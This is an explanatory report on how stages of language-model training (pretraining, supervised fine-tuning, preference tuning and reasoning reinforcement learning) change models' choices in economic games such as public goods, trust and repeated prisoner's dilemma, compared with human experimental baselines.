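# How RLHF and reasoning reinforcement learning shift language models' economic behavior away from human baselines

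## Training stages, economic games and what people do in them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people. They then train it further to follow instructions, to give answers that people like and, in recent models, to solve problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Economists have spent about forty years measuring how people share, trust and cooperate in short games with real money at stake. Researchers now put language models through the same games, and the models often behave differently from people. Some give away more, while others keep more or cooperate less. Knowing which stage of training changes a model's behavior, and in which direction, could help explain why a model takes money that it could have shared. The cause might be its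 imitation of people, the reward in its training, or the instructions in its prompt.

### What each stage optimizes

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts a network's weights to make the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text more probable. Training minimizes the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over a collection of text and produces a base model. This objective doesn't favor generous continuations over greedy ones, and if the collection contains both, a well-trained base model has to give some probability to both. Given the opening of a transcript from an economics experiment, the model continues with whatever such transcripts plausibly contain. This is a reason to expect it to behave somewhat like people, though people in stories and forum posts aren't the same as people in a laboratory.

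Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but applies it to different text. The developer collects prompts with example answers written by people or other models, and trains the network to imitate those answers, so it learns to respond to requests as an assistant would. Even examples with no questions about money could teach a considerate or analytical manner, which the model might carry into a game.

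In preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a separate reward model r to these choices, usually so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that r scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) where this stage began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods change the probabilities of answers that the starting checkpoint could already give.

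The behavior raters approve of can differ from how people actually behave. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue that preference tuning favors cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, whereas people in strategic situations also bluff and retaliate. They also cite earlier findings that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied, and theoretical work that attributes this to the standard objective.

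In reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL), a program replaces the rater. The model writes a long chain of thought and an answer, and the program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code, without grading tone or kindness. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. A habit of searching for the one best answer might carry over to a game with numbers in it, but neither this reward nor the usual objectives of the earlier stages include earning money from other players.

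Reasoning RL normally follows SFT, but developers combine it with preference tuning in different orders, and some models get only one of the two. The label "aligned" does not distinguish between these cases. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) follows seven open-weight lineages (series of checkpoints descended from one base model) from Base through SFT to a checkpoint called Aligned. The last step is DPO, RLHF or GRPO, depending on the lineage. Shapira and colleagues call any model "aligned" if it has training beyond next-token prediction, typically SFT and preference tuning together. The gap they measure between base and aligned models therefore includes the effect of SFT, which Liu and colleagues measure separately.

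### Five games and their human baselines

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about their own payoff gives nothing. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, analyzed the choices of 7,236 people, in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. On average, they gave 4.3 units out of 10; 51% gave exactly half, 9% gave nothing and 8% gave everything. Older experiments, many of them with students, found less generosity. According to Lehtinen (2024), in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis put the mean gift at about 28% of the money, and about 36% of dictators kept all of it. A model that gives 35% is therefore less generous than people if the researcher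 compares it with the six-country sample, but more generous if the baseline is Engel's average.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A payoff-maximizing responder accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects to face one offers the smallest amount possible. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Human proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26% in Peru to 51% in Japan.

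A proposer who expects people to refuse low offers may offer well above the minimum out of self-interest, so the 40% is not a measure of kindness alone. "Payoff-rational" therefore has to mean choosing the action that earns the most given one's beliefs about the other player.

The trust game has the same complication. A trustor decides how much of an endowment to send, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and a trustee decides how much to send back. A payoff-maximizing trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who foresees this sends nothing. In the six-country samples, trustors sent 60% of their endowment on average and trustees returned 34% of what they had available. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Kovacs and colleagues report its averages as 50% sent and 37% returned.

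When a trustor in the six-country study sent 5 of their 10 units, the 5 tripled to 15, and the trustee, who also started with 10, then held 25. Returning 5 let the trustor break even, and returning 10 left both players with 15. Trustees' returns clustered at those two amounts and averaged 37% of the 25, or about 9 units, which is also what trustors expected. Sending 5 units therefore earned an average profit of about 4, so a selfish trustor with accurate beliefs about people would have sent them. Even so, the amount a person gave as dictator predicted how much they sent better than the amount they expected back did. The dictator's gift, the trustee's return and the responder's decision to accept or refuse are cleaner measures of selfishness in these games because no other player can respond to them.

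The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players hold 20 points each and choose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing. Each player ends up with

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions,

where 0.4 is 1.6 divided by 4, the marginal per-capita return. If everybody contributes everything, the pool of 80 becomes 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider keeps 20 and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pool, for 44 in all, while the other three earn 24 each. Every point a player contributes costs that player 0.6 and earns the group as a whole an extra 0.6. In a single round, then, the payoff-maximizer contributes nothing whatever the others do, and contributing nothing is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices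 from which no player gains by changing only their own.

An average contribution in a public goods game means little unless the multiplier and group size are also reported. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that people contribute more when the marginal per-capita return is higher, when they can talk to one another and when the group stays together. Experienced participants contribute less. Many players also give more when they believe others will, and Ananish Chaudhuri calls them conditional cooperators in a survey of these experiments.

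In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the cooperator loses ℓ. If there is only one round, a payoff-maximizer defects. Suppose instead that the game continues after every round with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. Cooperating throughout earns 1/(1 − δ) in expectation, while defecting now earns 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore earns at least as much if δ is at least g/(1 + g). Because a selfish player can do best by cooperating with a patient partner, a low cooperation rate in this game is weak evidence of payoff-maximizing.

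Dal Bó and Fréchette assembled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They used these to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round when g and ℓ are both 0.5, which makes the threshold for δ one third.

| Repeated games played, including this one | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

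Newcomers hardly distinguish a game that will probably end right away from one that will probably continue, but after fifteen games they distinguish them sharply. A language model given the game in a single prompt has had no such practice, though its training data may include a lot of game theory, so it isn't obvious which row of the table is the right human baseline for it.

### Average level, spread and response to payoffs

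The table also shows why one average cannot settle whether a model behaves like people. Beginners and veterans cooperate about equally often at δ = 0.5, the middle column, but moving δ from its lowest value to its highest raises cooperation by about 13 percentage points among beginners and by 61 among veterans. Testing only δ = 0.5 would miss this difference. Similarly, a model can match the human average but respond quite differently to payoffs, or respond to payoffs as people do from a higher or lower starting point.

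A model can match people's average choice without matching the spread of their choices. One that gave exactly 4 units in every dictator game would come close to the mean in the six-country samples, but it would miss the half of participants who split evenly and the minorities who gave nothing or everything. This failure is often impossible to detect from published averages. Oosterbeek and colleagues had no data on how offers varied within each study, because the original papers usually didn't report it, so their 40% average can only be used to check a model's average offer. The spread of a model's answers also depends partly on how researchers sample them. Liu and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7 and discard the least likely tokens, which are ordinary settings that make rare choices even rarer. Even a perfect match in spread would compare variation between thousands of people with variation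 between repeated answers from one network.

In the ultimatum experiments, raising the stakes lowered people's offers only slightly. The pie ranged from 0.0035% to 17.6% of a country's yearly output per person, and the offered share fell by less than 6 percentage points across that range. Stakes can matter more in the dictator game. Lehtinen describes an experiment in Bangladeshi villages in which recipients received 25% when the sum was about a day's wage and 3.7% when it was about five months' income. In the ultimatum game, language models keep a larger share of $10,000 than of $10, according to a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

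In some games, a strong response to payoffs is the opposite of selfish calculation, though it can look selfish. In the four-player public goods game, raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.4 increases the marginal per-capita return from 0.4 to 0.6. In a single round, a player who maximizes their own payoff contributes nothing at either return, while people contribute more when the return is higher.

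### Playing a game and predicting how people play it

A researcher can ask a model to make its own choice or to forecast a person's. Shapira and colleagues study forecasts. They give a model the rules and history of a real game up to the point where a participant had to decide, take the probabilities it assigns to words such as "accept" and "reject", and rescale these to sum to one. Then they compare the result with what the participant did. They point out that a model that always played the Nash equilibrium would predict people poorly, because people systematically depart from it. Conversely, a model might correctly forecast that many people in the dictator game keep everything, but still give half when it plays.

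For a base model, predicting what people choose and making a choice are nearly the same task. The model has no role of its own, so when it completes the sentence "I choose to give", the number it writes amounts to a prediction about the kind of person who would have written such a text. Post-training gives the model the role of an assistant, and the assistant's choice can differ from the model's predictions about other people. A good forecast from a post-trained model is therefore weak evidence of how it will play, and odd play doesn't show that it can no longer predict people's behavior.

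### The comparison that would isolate one stage

To attribute a change in behavior to one stage of training, a researcher would give the same prompt to two checkpoints from the same lineage that differ only by that stage, then compare their answers with those of people who faced the same rules and payoffs. Each of these steps is difficult in practice.

Post-trained models are trained with special markers around the user's and assistant's turns, and base models normally are not, so the same wording can favor one of them. Shapira and colleagues therefore give each model its native format in the main test, then run both models in plain text and both in the chat format. Liu and colleagues use self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same checkpoint, so changing the checkpoint also changes its opponents and the history that builds up between them. To address this, they add tests in which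 different checkpoints respond to identical records of past play. They also compare each post-trained checkpoint with its own base model, so the shifts they measure are not necessarily shifts away from human behavior.

Comparing a model with human participants requires matching more than the game's payoffs. People in these experiments usually play for cash and a model doesn't, though this may matter little in the dictator game, where Engel's meta-analysis found no significant difference between real and hypothetical money. Johnson and Mislin found that people send significantly different amounts in the trust game when their counterpart is simulated. The setting also matters. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes two experiments on mobile phones in which trustors sent 29 and 38 units out of 100, well below the usual half.

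Closed commercial models seldom allow such a comparison, because their makers usually sell access only to the finished model and keep the base model, intermediate checkpoints and most training details private. A company's chat and reasoning models may differ in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning examples as well as in reasoning RL. The interface may also omit the token probabilities that forecasting tests rely on. Experiments on these models can show that a product behaves differently from people, but they can rarely show which training stage caused the difference. Open-weight lineages provide cleaner evidence about stages, but those of Liu and colleagues are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

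## Seven model lineages tested at three training stages

Liu and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints, three from each of seven lineages, on the same seven games. The aligned checkpoint comes from DPO in OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3, from RLHF in InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, and from reinforcement learning on math problems in DeepSeekMath. On average, models cooperate less after post-training, and post-trained models lose more cooperation when they can see more past rounds. But both averages depend heavily on a few lineages, and some base models cooperate often only because they choose the same action whatever the payoffs.

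### The games and the instructions

Five of the games give every player the same two options. In the public goods game, three or five players each contribute or keep a single unit, and the marginal per-capita return α is between 0.4 and 0.8. In the common-pool game, three players each take a small or a large amount from a shared resource, and each unit earns less as the total taken rises. In one setting, players earn 3.3 points each if all three take the small amount and 2.7 if all three take the large amount, yet each player earns more by taking the large amount, whatever the others do. The donation game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the other two.

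In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays, so a second volunteer pays without adding any benefit. In the assurance game, players choose between a safe 3 points and a project that pays slightly more if enough of them join and nothing otherwise. Joining is risky but involves no sacrifice, since a player who expects the others to join earns the most by joining too.

The sixth game is a trust game with one investor and two trustees. The last is the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus a bonus, and the other receives the lower claim minus a penalty. A high claim counts as cooperative because each player can gain by slightly undercutting the other.

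Varying the costs, returns and group sizes gives 84 payoff settings. In each setting, every checkpoint made 20 one-shot choices and played ten 200-round games against copies of itself. It could see the previous two rounds in five of those games and the previous forty in the other five. For each choice, the model wrote a rationale and then picked an action label. In the repeated games, the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal.

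Under these instructions, even a selfish player can do best by cooperating. If the player's partners cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when the chance of another round is at least 75% in the least favorable public goods setting, or 91% in the least favorable donation setting. At 99%, a patient, selfish player with such partners would cooperate in every setting of both games. Groups that contribute less also earn less, and Liu and colleagues found that the post-trained models earned fewer points on average than the base models in both games.

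### Average cooperation with forty rounds visible

At the highest return in the public goods game, base models contributed 59.8% of the time, SFT models 43.2% and aligned models 42.2%. The table gives the averages for six games, at the payoffs most and least favorable to cooperation. For the traveler's dilemma, it gives the average claim, scaled from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest).

| Game | Most favorable payoffs: base / SFT / aligned | Least favorable payoffs: base / SFT / aligned |
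|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8 / 43.2 / 42.2 | 57.2 / 33.7 / 31.4 |
| Common pool | 68.0 / 31.4 / 23.6 | 65.6 / 27.1 / 19.5 |
| Donation | 54.3 / 15.9 / 11.7 | 54.3 / 13.4 / 8.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 80.6 / 51.9 / 46.0 | 70.2 / 42.3 / 33.8 |
| Assurance | 87.2 / 80.8 / 85.2 | 87.3 / 75.0 / 76.4 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 39.6 / 67.2 / 62.6 | 37.9 / 67.4 / 60.4 |

Outside the traveler's dilemma, SFT models cooperated less than base models in 66 of 68 settings, and aligned models did so in 64. The gap was largest where cooperating lowers the player's own payoff in every round, and it was small in the assurance game. In the traveler's dilemma, post-trained models cooperated more than base models, making much higher claims, so post-training did not simply make the models more competitive.

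Post-trained models also respond more to payoffs than base models do. As α falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a linear fit to the contribution rates drops by 2.9 points for base models, 9.8 for SFT models and 10.5 for aligned models. People also contribute less when the return is lower, so post-training moves the models toward human behavior here. The traveler's dilemma shows no such shift. In a 1999 experiment by Capra and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, people named lower claims when the penalty was larger, but SFT models' average claim stays at about 67 while the parameter that sets the penalty rises eightfold.

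### Lineages that move in opposite directions

The averages combine very different models. The next table shows each lineage's contribution rate in the public goods game at the highest return, with forty rounds visible. The last column shows how many percentage points cooperation changes when the visible record grows from two rounds to forty, averaged over all games except the traveler's dilemma.

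| Lineage and last stage | Public goods: base / SFT / aligned (%) | Change from 2 to 40 rounds: base / SFT / aligned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B (DPO) | 20.3 / 8.5 / 16.1 | +1.7 / −13.5 / −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B (DPO) | 99.8 / 40.7 / 34.1 | 0.0 / −16.1 / −18.1 |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 47.9 / 56.8 / 90.6 | +1.3 / −2.4 / −4.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 98.5 / 50.6 / 45.4 | +1.4 / −6.0 / −12.9 |
| InternLM2 7B (RLHF) | 36.9 / 46.4 / 54.4 | −7.6 / −2.3 / −2.8 |
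| DeepSeekMath 7B (mathematical RL) | 98.6 / 35.6 / 3.8 | +0.9 / −5.6 / −9.7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B (RLHF) | 16.8 / 63.9 / 50.7 | −6.0 / −10.9 / −19.7 |

Zephyr's contributions in the public goods game rise from about 48% to 91%, mostly at the DPO stage. But its cooperation in the donation game falls from 47% to 32% after SFT and to 19% after DPO. In both games, a player can give something up so that others gain more, so a general increase in generosity can't explain the public goods result. Results also differ among the four lineages that finish with DPO, which suggests that the preference data, or the checkpoint DPO starts from, matters more than the method.

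DeepSeekMath moves the other way, from 99% to 36% after SFT and to 4% after mathematical RL. The final model also cooperates in only 6% of donation choices and 9% of common-pool choices at the most favorable payoffs, but it joins the assurance project 88% of the time. Its public goods contributions stay between 3% and 4% at every return. A player who worked out the best move for a single round would behave much like this, because keeping the unit always earns more in that round and joining the project earns more if the others join. The traveler's dilemma is an exception, since the same reasoning leads to the lowest claim there, but the model's average claim is about 70 out of 100. Some commercial reasoning models also contribute little in public goods games, but one lineage isn't enough to establish that mathematical training is the cause.

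In the public goods game, differences between lineages account for about 91% of the variation in the gap between SFT and base models, and payoff settings within a lineage account for only 9%. An average over seven lineages therefore depends heavily on which seven the researchers chose.

### Whether base models are more cooperative

The base models' overall contribution rate of 60% does not describe any of the seven individually. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contribute more than 98% of the time at every return, while the other four contribute between 3% and 49% of the time.

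Much of the apparent loss of cooperation comes from three base models that almost always pick the cooperative action. Without their lineages, the public goods result reverses. At the highest return, the remaining four lineages average 30% as base models, 44% after SFT and 53% as aligned models. In the donation game, cooperation still falls, but only from 23% to 19% and then 16%. More of the decline remains in the common-pool game, where the average goes from 47% to 31% and then 29%.

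Those three hardly respond to the payoffs. SmolLM2's base model chooses the cooperative action more than 99% of the time in all five two-option games, however much payoff it gives up by doing so. In the traveler's dilemma, its average claim is only about 4 out of 100, which is close to the least cooperative choice available. A preference for a particular action label could produce both results. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by largely the same team, labeled the cooperative action in the public goods game A0 and the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma A3. If *COOPSHIFT* orders its labels similarly, a model that nearly always picks the first label would look very cooperative in one game and very uncooperative in the other. This explanation fits the other two models less well, since their average claims are around 30.

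Two more base models respond almost as little to payoffs, but their choices look closer to coin flips. InternLM2's base model cooperates between 35% and 46% of the time across the five games, and Zephyr's cooperates about half the time in three of them. Only the base models of OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade behave clearly differently from game to game. Both almost never donate and nearly always join the assurance project. OLMo 3's base model volunteers 83% of the time when the cost is low and 30% when it is high.

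Repetition might also keep a base model at 99%. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) studied repetition in the small OLMo 2 1B lineage, using positions from Sokoban (a puzzle game), Connect Four and Othello. Gumaan wrote a failed move into the transcript, added a message that it had failed, and measured how the move's probability changed when the model had to choose again. In the base model, the log-probability rose by 0.52 per token, which makes a one-token move about 1.7 times as likely. Almost all of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the failure message, so it came from having the move in the transcript. SFT reduced the increase by only about 0.10. DPO reduced it by a further 0.30, leaving an increase that could be zero, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then changed it little.

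The same copying may explain cooperation in *COOPSHIFT*, but this is an inference. Gumaan tested one small lineage on 60 positions from board and puzzle games, with no payoffs to share. Still, a forty-round record of a three-player game contains 120 actions, and if nearly all of them are contributions, a model that copies will keep contributing.

Copying alone doesn't explain where the contributions come from. If the first choices were random, copying would lead some groups to keep their units, but all five SmolLM2 runs stayed near 100% contribution. Something else, such as a label preference, would have to make the first choices cooperative. The timing also fits poorly, because copying in OLMo 2 weakened mainly at DPO, while cooperation in SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 dropped most sharply at SFT. Gumaan also found that in eight instruction-tuned models, a record of failed moves lowered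 the probability of those the model had been likely to play. However, those moves came with a failure message, and contributions don't. Swapping the labels and starting games from mixed records would help separate the two explanations.

A player that contributes 99% of the time regardless of the return doesn't show people's conditional, payoff-sensitive cooperation, though base models can still be better at predicting people's choices.

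### Why more visible history lowers cooperation

Extending the visible record from two rounds to forty lowers cooperation by 1.2 points for base models, 8.1 for SFT models and 10.9 for aligned models. The decline is therefore 9.8 points larger for aligned models than for base models. Of that difference, 6.9 points appear after SFT and 2.8 after the last stage, so Liu and colleagues place most of it at SFT. Their mean and spread across lineages imply a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 points for the SFT part, which barely excludes zero. The interval for the last stage includes zero.

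OLMo 3 and SmolLM2 account for about two thirds of the extra decline at SFT. In the other five lineages, SFT adds an average of 3.4 points and the last stage adds 4.5. InternLM2 is an exception, since its base model declines more than either post-trained checkpoint.

SmolLM2's base model picks the cooperative action almost every time, so a longer record changes nothing. SFT may have made the model start responding to its circumstances, including bad partners. That would be different from making a cooperative player unforgiving, though both changes would appear in the average as a larger effect of history.

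The content of the game history matters more than its length. *The Memory Curse* tests seven released models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, in four games, and a longer history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In its trust game, replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation. The decline was also often smaller when models gave a decision without written reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. *COOPSHIFT* requires every checkpoint to write a rationale. A post-trained model may review past defections more thoroughly in its rationale than its base model does, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

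SFT can also raise cooperation. *The Memory Curse* fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on public goods rationales selected for thinking ahead. With 80 rounds visible, the model's contribution rate rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and its cooperation in a trust game it had not trained on rose from 35% to 100%. The rationales weren't selected for cooperation, but 98% of them ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate by imitation. Either way, SFT doesn't always move cooperation in the same direction, and the choice of training examples can determine the result.

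Self-play makes the decline harder to interpret, because if a model withdraws after a defection, its copies may withdraw in turn and fill the record with defections. In one of their tests on identical records, Liu and colleagues compared SFT and aligned models' choices in saved public goods games with the records shown and hidden. When the game might continue, showing the records lowered contributions by 16.3 points in SFT models and 22.0 in aligned models. In an announced final round, the reductions were 15.7 and 12.0 points. Past play therefore affects these models' choices even when their own partners didn't produce it, though hiding the records also shortened the prompt. The test didn't include base models, so the claim that post-training strengthens the effect still depends on the self-play results.

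People can also cooperate less when they remember more. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which participants in groups of eight saw between zero and four past encounters, and cooperation peaked in the middle of that range. It is not clear how people would behave if they saw forty past rounds.

### One-shot choices and announced final rounds

In one-shot public goods decisions, aligned models contribute 8.6 points more than SFT models. In repeated play with forty rounds visible, they contribute 0.8 points less. The same reversal occurs in the common-pool game, from 3.5 points more to 7.1 less, and in the volunteer's dilemma, from 2.7 more to 7.3 less. A researcher who ran only one-shot games would conclude that the last training stage makes models more cooperative. The size of the shift between one-shot and repeated play varies widely across lineages, except in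 the volunteer's dilemma, where all seven shift in the same direction. In the public goods game, the shift averages 9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 20 across lineages.

To test whether models follow the stated payoffs when no future remains, Liu and colleagues told the checkpoints either that the round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. The checkpoints also received either scripted records or none. In the public goods game, the models contributed 73.7% of the time in the announced last round, averaged across training stages, and 73.2% when the game would probably continue. Keeping the unit always earns more in a final round, so most last-round contributions were not payoff-rational. The prospect of further rounds had a much larger effect in the common-pool game, raising restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 in SFT models and 25 in aligned models. Post-trained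 models can apparently take the future into account, but do so only in some games.

### Nemotron-Cascade's seven checkpoints

Nemotron-Cascade allows a closer look at the later stages because its developers released a checkpoint after each one. Their training report, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also describes what each stage rewarded. Liu and colleagues tested all seven checkpoints on a slightly different set of 82 payoff settings. The table gives average cooperation, again excluding the traveler's dilemma.

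| Stage | What the training imitated or rewarded | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The next token of text | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| SFT | Example answers, many with long reasoning from other models | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RLHF | Scores from a model of human preferences | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Instruction-following RL | Meeting explicit constraints, such as a word limit | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
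| Mathematical RL | Correct final answers | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Code RL | Programs that pass tests | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Software RL | Code repairs that resemble a reference repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

SFT lowered one-shot cooperation by 19 points. The developers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write many of the example answers in mathematics, code and science, so SFT in this lineage included imitating another model's long chains of thought. Some of the influence of reasoning RL could have entered through those examples before the lineage had any reinforcement learning of its own.

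RLHF raised one-shot cooperation by about 12 points but lowered it by 7 when forty rounds were visible. The drop in cooperation from extending the record from two rounds to forty nearly doubled, from 10.6 points to 19.9. The developers excluded mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts, so mathematical problems can't be responsible for these changes. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the chain of thought before it, and generally gave low scores to answers that ran on without finishing. The developers also dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting checkpoint, so this stage could move the model further than ordinary RLHF.

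Instruction-following RL produced the largest gain, raising cooperation by 17 points when forty rounds were visible. For this model, the developers ran the stage only in the mode that answers without a chain of thought. A program checked whether each answer met its constraints, and the reward did not include generosity or payoffs. Cooperation may have risen because the model became better at pursuing the prompt's goal of long-run points. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF had lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 70.8 to 50.1, and this stage raised it to 90.4.

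However, a model that pursued points more effectively should still respond to the payoffs, and this one almost stopped doing so as its cooperation rose. In the five symmetric two-option games, the fitted drop in cooperation from the most to the least favorable payoffs shrank from 12.6 points to 0.8.

With forty rounds visible, the mathematical stage changed cooperation by +1.6 points, the code stage by −2.0 and the software stage by −1.3. Repeated runs of a single checkpoint differed by about as much, so these changes may be noise. The response to payoffs seemed to return, reaching 6.8 points after mathematical RL and 12.6 after code RL, though it also varied a lot between runs. With forty rounds visible, the final model cooperated almost as often as the base model, 54.3% of the time against 54.5%. But its cooperation fell by 10.4 points when the record grew from two rounds to forty, compared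 with 6.4 points for the base model.

Rewarding correct mathematical answers in reinforcement learning is evidently not enough to make a model stop cooperating. DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade both had this training, but only DeepSeekMath's cooperation collapsed. The two lineages also differ in their base models and SFT examples, and Nemotron-Cascade had already gone through RLHF and instruction-following RL. Rewarding correct answers may still make a model stop cooperating in combination with other training.

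### How far these results are from a human baseline

No people played these games under the same rules, but Dal Bó and Fréchette's data allow a rough comparison for the donation game. In their notation, the game's most favorable payoffs give g and ℓ of about 0.71, which is somewhat less favorable to cooperation than the 0.5 in the earlier table. With an 89.5% chance of another round, people in that table cooperated in the first round 62% of the time as beginners and 81% after fifteen games. The models' average cooperation rates are 54% for base, 16% for SFT and 12% for aligned.

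That gap is large enough to suggest that small post-trained models cooperate less than people in this game. But the human figures come from first rounds between two players with cash at stake, while the model figures are averages over 200 rounds among three copies of one checkpoint. An unforgiving model playing its own copies has no partner who will forgive a defection, as some people in a group usually would. Self-play also can't show whether the same checkpoint would cooperate much more with human partners or exploit them.

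It is also unclear whether results from such small models extend to larger ones. In *The Memory Curse*, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B contributed in every round of the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, although it was post-trained and had to write out its reasoning first.

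## Predicting people's choices with base and post-trained models

Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints with one another, but not with people who had played the same games. Shapira and colleagues tested whether base models or their post-trained counterparts better predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. They used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 open-weight families, ranging from 0.1 to 72 billion parameters. Base models predict people much better in games with several rounds, but post-trained models usually do better in one-shot games and in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues attribute both results to a "normative bias" from post-training. Their data support part of that explanation, but "normative" covers two norms that sometimes conflict.

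### The games people played

Three of the four data sets come from games in *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), which were designed to let players argue in ordinary language. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. After each rejection, the money loses value at a fixed rate, which the instructions described as inflation. Suppose the sum is $10,000 and loses 10% of its value per round. Accepting 40% right away is worth $4,000, but getting half in the next round is worth $4,500. A payoff-rational player's choice therefore depends on whether they expect the other player to agree to an even split. The data contain 1,788 decisions to accept or reject.

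In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to buy it at a fixed price. The seller profits from every sale, so in a single round the buyer has no reason to trust the description, but over 20 rounds the buyer can learn whether the seller tells the truth. People made 3,180 decisions as buyers. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller take turns naming prices for one item, and people made 1,182 decisions to accept, reject or walk away.

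The remaining 3,900 decisions come from 195 people who each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

People in these games played against language models, or against moves that researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4. *GLEE* showed participants only a name for their opponent, such as Alice, while participants in the other two games knew they might face a machine. People who knew they were playing against other people might have chosen differently.

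### Reading a prediction from token probabilities

Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt at the point in a data record where the participant's decision would appear, so that the next token would name a choice. They rescaled the probabilities of the possible choices to sum to one. If a model assigned 0.60 to "accept", 0.30 to "reject" and 0.10 to other tokens, its predicted probability of acceptance was 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. The model generated no text, so neither random sampling nor written reasoning affected the result.

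They then calculated the correlation between a model's predictions and people's decisions, coding acceptance, purchase or cooperation as 1 and anything else as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. Each pair could enter one comparison in each of the four game families, for 480 in total, but two filters reduced these to 235:

- The mass filter dropped a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the words that name a choice. Below that level, the rescaled predictions say little about what the model expects.
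- The correlation filter dropped a pair if both models' correlations with people were below 0.3, since a contest between two poor predictors is mostly noise.

A correlation measures how closely predictions rise and fall with people's choices. It doesn't depend on the predictions' average level, so overestimating everyone's chance of cooperating by 20 percentage points wouldn't lower a model's score. It doesn't depend on their range either, so a model whose predictions vary only between 98% and 99% can still have the highest correlation.

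### Base models win once a game has a history

The table counts the pairs in which each model predicted people better, after filtering.

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| All four families | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
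| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

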